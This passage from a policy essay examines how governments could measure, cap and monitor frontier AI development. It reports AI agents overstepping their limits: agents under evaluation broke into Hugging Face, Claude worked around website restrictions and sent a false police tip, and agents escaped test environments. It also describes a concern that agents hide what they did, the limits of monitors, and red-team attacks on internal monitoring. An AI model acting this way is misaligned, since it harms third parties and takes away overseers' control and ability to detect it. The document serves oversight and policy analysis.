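The most common objection to all these plans is that other developers, above all in China, would not slow down. Amodei answers, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic's disclosure about compute weakens this answer somewhat. As backslashN points out, many proposed international agreements assume that only a few very large clusters can produce dangerous models, so inspectors could watch only those. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the requirement keeps falling, inspectors will have to watch many more clusters, and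 a lead in chips will protect the leaders for less time.

Other critics think a limit could make development more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) takes up Kaplan's point that a cap on pretraining gives companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A model that has learned to get high scores may learn to deceive whoever awards them. This objection applies to a cap on loss alone, but it is weaker against a cap on research compute, which restricts both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

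Limits also delay benefits, such as new medicines, and protect leading companies, because a challenger cannot overtake a leader if both must stop at the same point. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break competition law, which is one reason to prefer a statute to a private agreement. The evidence dilemma is most acute for limits. The American Enterprise Institute's case for starting with compulsory transparency applies more strongly to a ban on training than to a reporting duty. Supporters of limits reply that recursive self-improvement could outpace any law that requires proof first, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace makes this reply stronger than it was a year ago.

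O'Shei takes a position between the two camps, agreeing that companies should have to demonstrate control before they train further, but wanting the test to be how a model behaves in an isolated environment, for example whether it stays within its permissions. O'Shei thinks compression of text does not correlate cleanly with real-world risk. Ivanov's results suggest that loss does track general capability fairly well once the release date is taken into account. But they don't measure how a model behaves when it has access to a live system, so O'Shei's objection about risk stands.

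### Comparing the measures

A law can use a measure that is easy to obtain early to decide which models need testing, then use the test results to decide what the developer must do. A testing rule that applies above 10²⁵ FLOP or within a set distance of the top of a public capabilities index would catch both very large models and unusually efficient ones, though it would find the efficient ones only after training. A limit on development would need a measure that closely tracks the danger and can be checked reliably, and no measure yet does both. Auditors would need deep access to check perplexity or research compute, and nobody has tied a particular level of either to a specific harm.

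| Measure | When the figure is known | Ease of checking | Resistance to gaming | Comparability between companies | Closeness to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Fairly easy with training records | Fair; generated data and outside compute are weak points | Good for operations, poor for what they achieve | Weak, and weaker each year |
| Revenue | After the financial year | Easy, from audited accounts | Good | Good | Very weak |
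| Tests for dangerous capabilities | After training | Hard; takes weeks and specialists | Poor if companies write and revise their own tiers | Poor without common tests | Closest |
| Capabilities index | After testing | Fairly easy for released models | Fair, if independent testers run the benchmarks | Good | Moderate; hides specific dangers |
| Pretraining loss | After pretraining, with forecasts earlier | Hard; needs the unreleased base model | Poor without expert auditors | Poor until there is a shared test text | Moderate for general ability, weak for behaviour |
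| Acceleration of AI research by AI | Months afterwards, with a wide range | Very hard; the best evidence is secret | Poor, since companies choose the baseline | Poor | Close for recursive self-improvement |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities research | Continuously, if companies keep logs | Hard; needs auditors | Depends on a strict definition | Fair with one definition | Indirect; concerns speed, not danger |

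## What governments can learn from inside AI companies

Governments cannot see company records of pretraining loss, research compute or the effect of AI on research without the companies' help. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), an early plan for government monitoring of AI, proposed studying what was already on sale or published and did not call for access to such records.

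Whittlestone and Clark proposed that officials test commercial AI products already in use for bias, robustness and potential for misuse. The precedent was a 2019 study in which NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Officials would also track new capabilities by counting research papers, following benchmark results and estimating from publications how much compute each advance had used. Officials would repeat all these measurements continually, because a single audit goes out of date when the developer updates the product. Governments would use the results to check compliance with the law, rank products, direct research funding, compare countries and get early warning of dangers. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives and hold the data themselves, even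 if universities or firms did some of the work. They also advised starting with small pilots tied to a specific policy need, because a measurement office could easily produce figures that were never used in a decision.

Much of this monitoring capacity now exists, but governments run only some of it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and the EU's AI Office receives reports on them, but the best-known public series on capabilities come from two private organisations, Epoch AI and METR. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that if governments did not build this capacity, others would, and that companies would pay for measurements that suited them. Others have built it, but the prediction about companies has not come true, at least in METR's case. Companies do, however, control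 much of what METR can see.

The most outdated part of the 2021 paper is a footnote that rules out privileged access to company information and would limit officials to what an ordinary customer could learn. This limit was reasonable when governments were worried about products like facial recognition, but it works badly when a company's strongest models are not available to customers. Clark's employer, Anthropic, has since begun to publish internal figures and to let outsiders examine its records.

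### Models without customers

A developer can use a new model for months before selling it, and during that time the model may help to build its successor. Public tests provide no information about the model before its release, and even afterwards they measure its abilities rather than its effect on the company's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models had a success rate of roughly 20% in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A government could follow that rise and still not know whether research at any company had sped up.

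Including unreleased models also raises the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz points out that from released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. That is much harder to argue when the internal models are included.

The law mostly does not require AI companies to tell governments about models they use internally. The EU's Model Report and China's registration test are both tied to release. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The companies write those assessments, and the public does not see them. Beyond these summaries, access depends on the companies' consent. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, OpenAI,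 Meta, Google and Anthropic let METR test models they used internally, read the models' reasoning and review private evidence about agents that might cause harm inside a company. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR might publish.

### Anthropic's three measures

On 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic published three measures of its own development work, along with their values. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company described its methods so that other developers could use them.

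Governments can learn from inside AI companies how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, graded on a scale adapted from Epoch AI. At the level called "AI leads", a person may give high-level instructions and supervise, but the AI does most of the work. 杨 gives figures for Anthropic in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the level below, "AI collaborates", and none of it was fully autonomous.

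The rise is steep, but the share of work AI does is not the same as the speed-up it produces. Suppose the 26% refers to human working time, AI does that part instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. The whole job then takes 74% as long, so research runs about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A larger speed-up would have to come from work on which people and AI collaborate, which the 26% excludes. A government that wants to know the pace of research has to measure it separately.

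The measure of oversight covers what agents do on Anthropic's systems. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at the same time. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions and found that its live monitoring had blocked about 0.002%, or one in 47,000, which is at least 21,000 blocked decisions in a month. As 杨 notes, the figure counts only what the monitor stopped, so it is not a rate of errors or of dangerous behaviour. It could be low because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses things, and an outsider can tell which only by testing the monitor. If testers planted 100 forbidden actions and the monitor stopped 80 (invented figures), and all the real blocks were justified, the true number of forbidden decisions would be nearer 26,000. In the spring of 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal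 monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, a safety research group.

The third measure is the allocation of compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. In the AI-driven part of that research, the share was about 12%. Wheatley quotes the company as saying it chose compute because it is among the inputs that outsiders can verify most easily. The total is easy to verify, but the 6% is harder because it depends on what Anthropic classes as safety work. The figures also cover only one week, which may not be typical.

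### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough outside examination of that question so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. According to METR's own list, quoted by Mowshowitz, it also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

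The headline estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks contain. The public evidence for it is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the 1.4 figure would be the misleading one.

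METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and calls the whole judgement substantially uncertain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held the main conclusion, so it was apparently not unanimous.

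Cotra reasons that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Capabilities improve through better methods and more training compute. Suppose methods used to supply 0.6 units of progress a year and compute 0.4. If the total doubles to 2 while compute still supplies 0.4, methods must supply 1.6, or 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Finding new methods takes both labour and compute for experiments, and in a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to √(labour × compute). If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra estimates roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally estimate about twelve times.

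The agreement between ten and twelve is not very reassuring, because Cotra's figure depends on a very simple model and staff are poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought a survey of how employees used the models gave little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research raised similar doubts about another staff survey, asking what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

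### How a figure changes on its way out

Public reports on the speed-up can also omit much of the detail in a company's private records. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but not yet twofold. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, which put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

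Nothing in the public sentence was false. But a factor of two was close to Anthropic's own threshold, and the public learned which side of that threshold the company thought it was on, but not how close it was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

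Precision can also be lost in the other direction. When METR's November assessment came out, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. AP omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3. An official who had read only Anthropic's public report in August and the news in November might have concluded that development had sped up sharply in ten weeks, when most of the change was in the wording.

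### What is a finding worth without its evidence?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and the public never saw most of the key evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers should not assume that the redactions hide decisive proof.

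Readers therefore have to judge the evaluator instead of the evidence. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that the pace has doubled. If an evaluator would report a doubling 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is not, the report should raise the minister's estimate to 63%. If the minister suspects that the evaluator saw a one-sided selection of documents, and so raises the 20% to 40%, the estimate rises only to 46%, and the minister should still think a doubling less likely than not.

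METR's record is some reason to trust it. In its review of the February report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It also wrote that, on the evidence presented, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since. An evaluator that wanted to please the company would have left most of this out. A year earlier, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also worked with both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could at least compare what the public would read with what the company knew.

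The arrangement is still weaker than a financial audit. The company decides whom to admit and what to redact, and it can refuse the next visit. There may also be no check on whether the secrecy is justified. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

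One remedy is to give governments access to evidence that the public cannot see. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The European Commission already has legal powers to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the company, would also help, because two teams that independently reached the same conclusion from the same secret evidence would be more convincing than one.

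### Evaluators who stay

An eleven-week visit shows what a company is like only during that period. Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several independent organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the three Anthropic published in September.

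Regulators of other dangerous industries have long embedded inspectors in the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. Because they work for the government, the plant's operator cannot remove them for reporting unwelcome findings. Anthropic's evaluators, by contrast, would be there at the company's invitation. This difference matters most in a crisis, when a company has the strongest reasons to restrict access and outsiders most need to know what is happening. Amodei wants embedded evaluators written into US law, which would deal with much of the problem if the law also settled who selects them, who pays them and what they may tell the government without the company's approval.

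Permanent evaluators can also grow too close to the people they watch, since they would share offices with them, depend on them for explanations and perhaps hope to work for them one day. Rotating the evaluators and drawing them from several organisations reduces that risk, but newcomers need weeks to understand the systems. The plan still looks worth trying, even in its voluntary form, because the alternative is short visits and whatever the company chooses to report in between.

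### Incident reports

Incident reporting is less demanding for companies than permanent inspection, and legislators have adopted it more readily than any other part of monitoring. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

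All these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so a developer that takes two months to notice an incident and reports it the next day has met every one. Short deadlines therefore do little unless the developer must also monitor its agents well, and none of these laws sets a maximum time for detection.

The definitions are also narrow. California's definition covers death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to get round its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes most near misses, although these happen far more often than disasters and other industries have learned most from them.

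Public incident databases are meant to catch what official reporting misses. Whittlestone and Clark cited the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, as a model for national monitoring, and the OECD now runs its own incident monitor. Both draw largely on press reports, so they can record a chatbot's bad advice or a wrongful arrest, but not an event inside a company that no journalist has heard about. They also don't count how many AI systems are in use, which means they can't show how often incidents occur relative to use. If recorded incidents rise from 20 to 30 while the number of agents in use triples, the rate per agent has halved, but a graph of the raw count would make it look as if things were getting worse.

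### A breach and a false tip

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject of its first thematic brief, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: a goal that people did not intend, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said all three had come together in a real system.

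The panel interprets the case in two ways. The simpler interpretation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The panel is more worried by the second, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring. The hiding matters most for incident reporting, because every deadline depends on the company being able to notice what its agents did. METR argued in October that the tools for observing agents now deserve the same protection as critical security systems.

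Somebody stopped the breach, but the panel's announcement omits who noticed it and how long after the first intrusion. Those facts would be the most useful to a regulator judging whether monitoring works. California's reporting duty apparently did not help, because of the compute threshold that McCandlish criticised.

The other case caused far less harm, and more is known about its timing. In July, during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so its recipients had little reason to investigate where it came from. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the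 model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Two months is four times as long as California allows for reporting a critical safety incident, and about twenty times as long as New York will allow. But a false tip that injured nobody would hardly count as one. The affected police force had no legal channel through which it could expect to hear about the case, and a database built from press reports could not have listed it until the company disclosed it. The case became public because Anthropic looked through its own records and published what it found.

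### Does EU law reach research testing?

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) explains that some lawyers argue the Commission has no power over such testing. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Parliament and the member states wanted to leave laboratories free to experiment, and a model with no users cannot harm them.

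The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether this includes an agent that leaves a simulation against its developer's wishes and breaks into another company's systems. The agent has certainly reached the real world, but its escape is a poor fit for the Act's definition.

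The lawyers' argument is much weaker for the police tip, because Anthropic had been selling Claude Haiku 4.5 since October 2025 and the July 2026 test therefore came after its release. The argument is stronger for unreleased models, which governments know least about. If it succeeds, the EU will depend on voluntary disclosure during the period when agents are newest and least understood. If it fails, developers may have to treat many internal experiments as regulated activity, which would slow down their work, including safety research. Legislators could instead settle the point by keeping the exemption for experiments that stay contained and ending it when a model affects someone else's system.

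On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps within the month. Both had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation may well be justified, but it also gives other developers a reason not to disclose such incidents. Aviation regulators faced this problem decades ago. In the United States, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty. AI law has no equivalent, although the UN panel points to aviation's incident reporting as a practice to adapt.

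### Secrets, security and cost

Anthropic's reason for its redactions should be taken seriously. If the redacted evidence would help rivals train stronger models, publishing it would speed up the process that monitoring is meant to keep within bounds, and developers abroad could read it as easily as a regulator. But outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects a method or avoids embarrassment. An independent person with access to the full text, such as a judge or a security-cleared official, could check this without publishing anything.

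Each additional reader of a company's documents is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government office that held the training details of every leading company would attract far more capable attackers. Inspectors can lower this risk by reading documents on the company's premises and taking away only their own conclusions, which is another reason to place inspectors there.

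METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take some 550 person-weeks a year, or about a dozen full-time specialists, far fewer than the 100 people whom the chairs of the EU Code wanted for the AI Office's safety unit. Hiring these specialists would be harder than paying for them, since the companies compete for the same people. The companies' own staff would also have to spend time on interviews and documents.

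Despite these drawbacks, disclosure would help to narrow a gap that Anthropic itself says it wants to "minimize", the one "between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Companies that disclose voluntarily attract headlines and investigations, while a competitor with the same problems and no public figures looks safer. A compulsory rule would spread that burden across developers without necessarily forcing them to reveal trade secrets. They could publish the result, its range and a list of what they have withheld, and give the evidence to a regulator bound to secrecy. The public would then have learned in August that Anthropic's estimate was close to two, without learning how any model was trained.

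## What countries can observe about AI development abroad

A regulator can fine a company in its own country for refusing to answer questions, but it has no such power over a company abroad. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so other governments, and these two when they observe each other, have to infer much of what they know about foreign developers from their chips, buildings, electricity use and released models.

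### Counting chips

Chips are a good starting point because few companies make them and most of those companies publish financial accounts. Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit doesn't account for memory, which matters a lot when people use a finished model. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 of an H100 but is arguably better at running models for users.

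ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source of AI chips available to Chinese companies.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rental of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
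| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have supplied worldwide. A second estimate, based on the computing power needed to train and run China's models, came to nearly the same number, which gives the total some support. ChinaTalk still expects the figure to be right only within a factor of ten.

Smuggling and rental cause most of the uncertainty. News of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised the 2025 estimate of smuggled H100-equivalents from 240,000 to 312,000. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power they rent to firms based in China, and none would say. Washington could therefore close part of this gap. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring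 cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but the rule never took effect.

Official Chinese figures leave the country's AI computing power uncertain. A reader of the article cited a government speech that put it at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents if officials counted 8-bit operations, but 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed.

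Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its entire domestic supply, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but still produce only about a ninth of the computing power.

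### The Horinger estimate, step by step

Sales figures show how many chips a country has but not where they are, so analysts look at data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, partly because several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. The paper's own building-by-building count is more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. These totals include ordinary data centres as well as those for AI.

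Estimates for a single site are easier to check. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) concluded that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has about 7% as much AI computing power as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

They began with satellite images. AI servers produce so much heat that the buildings need large cooling units outside, and one of Horinger's three zones has too few of them to hold many powerful AI chips. That left four buildings. To convert cooling into power, Epoch AI uses the formula

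IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. At a Google site in Nebraska, it estimated that seven towers provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At Horinger, it estimated that the four buildings had 286 megawatts of IT power.

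Not all of this is in use. Coloured "ghosts" around the fans in some images show that the fans were turning, and vapour above a tower also suggests activity. These signs indicate that three of the four buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the area, which leaves 170 megawatts in use.

No satellite can see the chips. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and installation, and arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100, and ChinaTalk's figures imply roughly 0.34 for a 910B:

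105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.34 ≈ 82,500

Epoch AI's fuller calculation gives 81,000 H100-equivalents. The figure for Colossus 2 is firmer, because SpaceX stated the number of processors there in the filing for its share offering. The filing describes two clusters of 110,000 processors each and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Each processor is worth about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the total at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, and 81,000 is 7.3% of that.

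The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, Horinger has between 3% and 13% of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the chips. If Horinger's 170 megawatts powered chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, which uses 946 megawatts, the share would be 18%, well outside the interval. Electricity supply alone is therefore a poor guide to computing power. Chips that efficient are unlikely at a site where Huawei owns the chips, but they would be a serious possibility at a site whose owner might have bought smuggled ones.

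Comparing two sites doesn't show how their countries compare overall. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites match or slightly exceed Horinger, and China's share of the world's chips is about twice the 7% figure.

### What satellites miss

Satellite images are most useful for checking claims about construction. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the site's steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that, less than three weeks earlier, the builders had not finished laying the foundations. Aerial photographs of the first Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for 15. The company removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

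Outsiders can see much less once a data centre is running. Cars outside show that staff are at work, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Images may not reveal who is using the chips either. Outsiders know from announcements that Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use the chips in Colossus 2, which SpaceX owns.

Analysts can also misread what they see. Epoch AI first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, so a government could copy the design to hide a site, at least until chips become too hot for it. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power (range 30% to 79%). Sites below 100 megawatts are the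 easiest to miss.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show how well a developer uses them. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods increase efficiency sixfold each year, enough to make up for a fourteenfold hardware disadvantage in about 18 months. A government that knew only the ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2 might therefore expect Chinese models to be a year and a half behind. American officials who tested one in April 2026 estimated that it was about eight months behind.

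### Learning from papers and released models

Publications sometimes provide the numbers needed to estimate a model's training compute. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But this estimate leaves out failed experiments and earlier models, and a developer can stop publishing such details to keep its methods secret.

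A released model is better evidence because anyone can test it. The eight-month estimate comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared the model with the best American ones on benchmarks. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of models on text tasks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed far faster than expected.

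Within a week, a joint government evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave a different result, presented in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A single estimate of the lag in months can therefore hide large differences between abilities, just as a capabilities index can.

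That result was soon outdated too. On 8 December, UK AISI reported that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated corporate networks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, explains that Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, while anyone can download the Chinese model. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The July and December tests differ, so they don't measure how fast the gap closed, but they show that an assessment of a foreign developer can become outdated in less than five months.

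Such tests may also come too late to help much. The July assessment appeared four days before Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, and foreign officials had no way to stop the release.

A strong model also may not reflect a country's own research. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, for instance by training on their answers. If so, Chinese developers might fall further behind when American companies block the extraction. The committee also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Part of its evidence is in a classified annex, so other governments cannot judge all of it.

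State evaluations can have a political purpose too. When NIST published an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek, the US commerce secretary presented it as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that American AI "dominates". The measurements may still be correct, but a government in Brazil or Indonesia would have good reason to want another evaluator's results as well. A joint evaluation by two allies would only partly address this concern. The results would be more persuasive if a country friendly with both the US and China repeated the evaluation.

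### Joint testing by governments

Ten governments cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, it began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the UK now coordinates it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members, which do not include China, as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

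The network has published three joint exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, members tested a model on two software platforms and examined how differences in method affected the results. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages in February 2025.

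The third and largest exercise tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one group, led by Singapore, used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. In English, they behaved safely about 40% of the time. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, while scores in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations reached about 99%. The two exercises used different tasks and models, so the gap is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe. Other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and their grades differed from those of human graders in 23% to 28% of cases, usually because they were too lenient.

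A second group, led by the UK, tested two models on cybersecurity tasks under different settings. Doubling the token limit hardly helped either model, but one became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its output. Faults in the simulated computers appeared in 13% to 40% of failed tasks, so the scores may have been too low. Two institutes could easily reach different verdicts on the same model if they did not agree on such details first.

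The network turned some of these lessons into its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable settings, elicitation and record-keeping. The guidance is useful groundwork for a shared pass mark, but members can learn little from it about any particular developer. The third exercise used unnamed models and was meant to improve methods rather than judge capabilities. The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises do not include the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

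### Verifying an agreement

Joint tests involve models that testers can already use. If states agreed to limit large training runs, they would also have to check for undisclosed models. Most proposals for doing so combine a chip register, inspections and training records.

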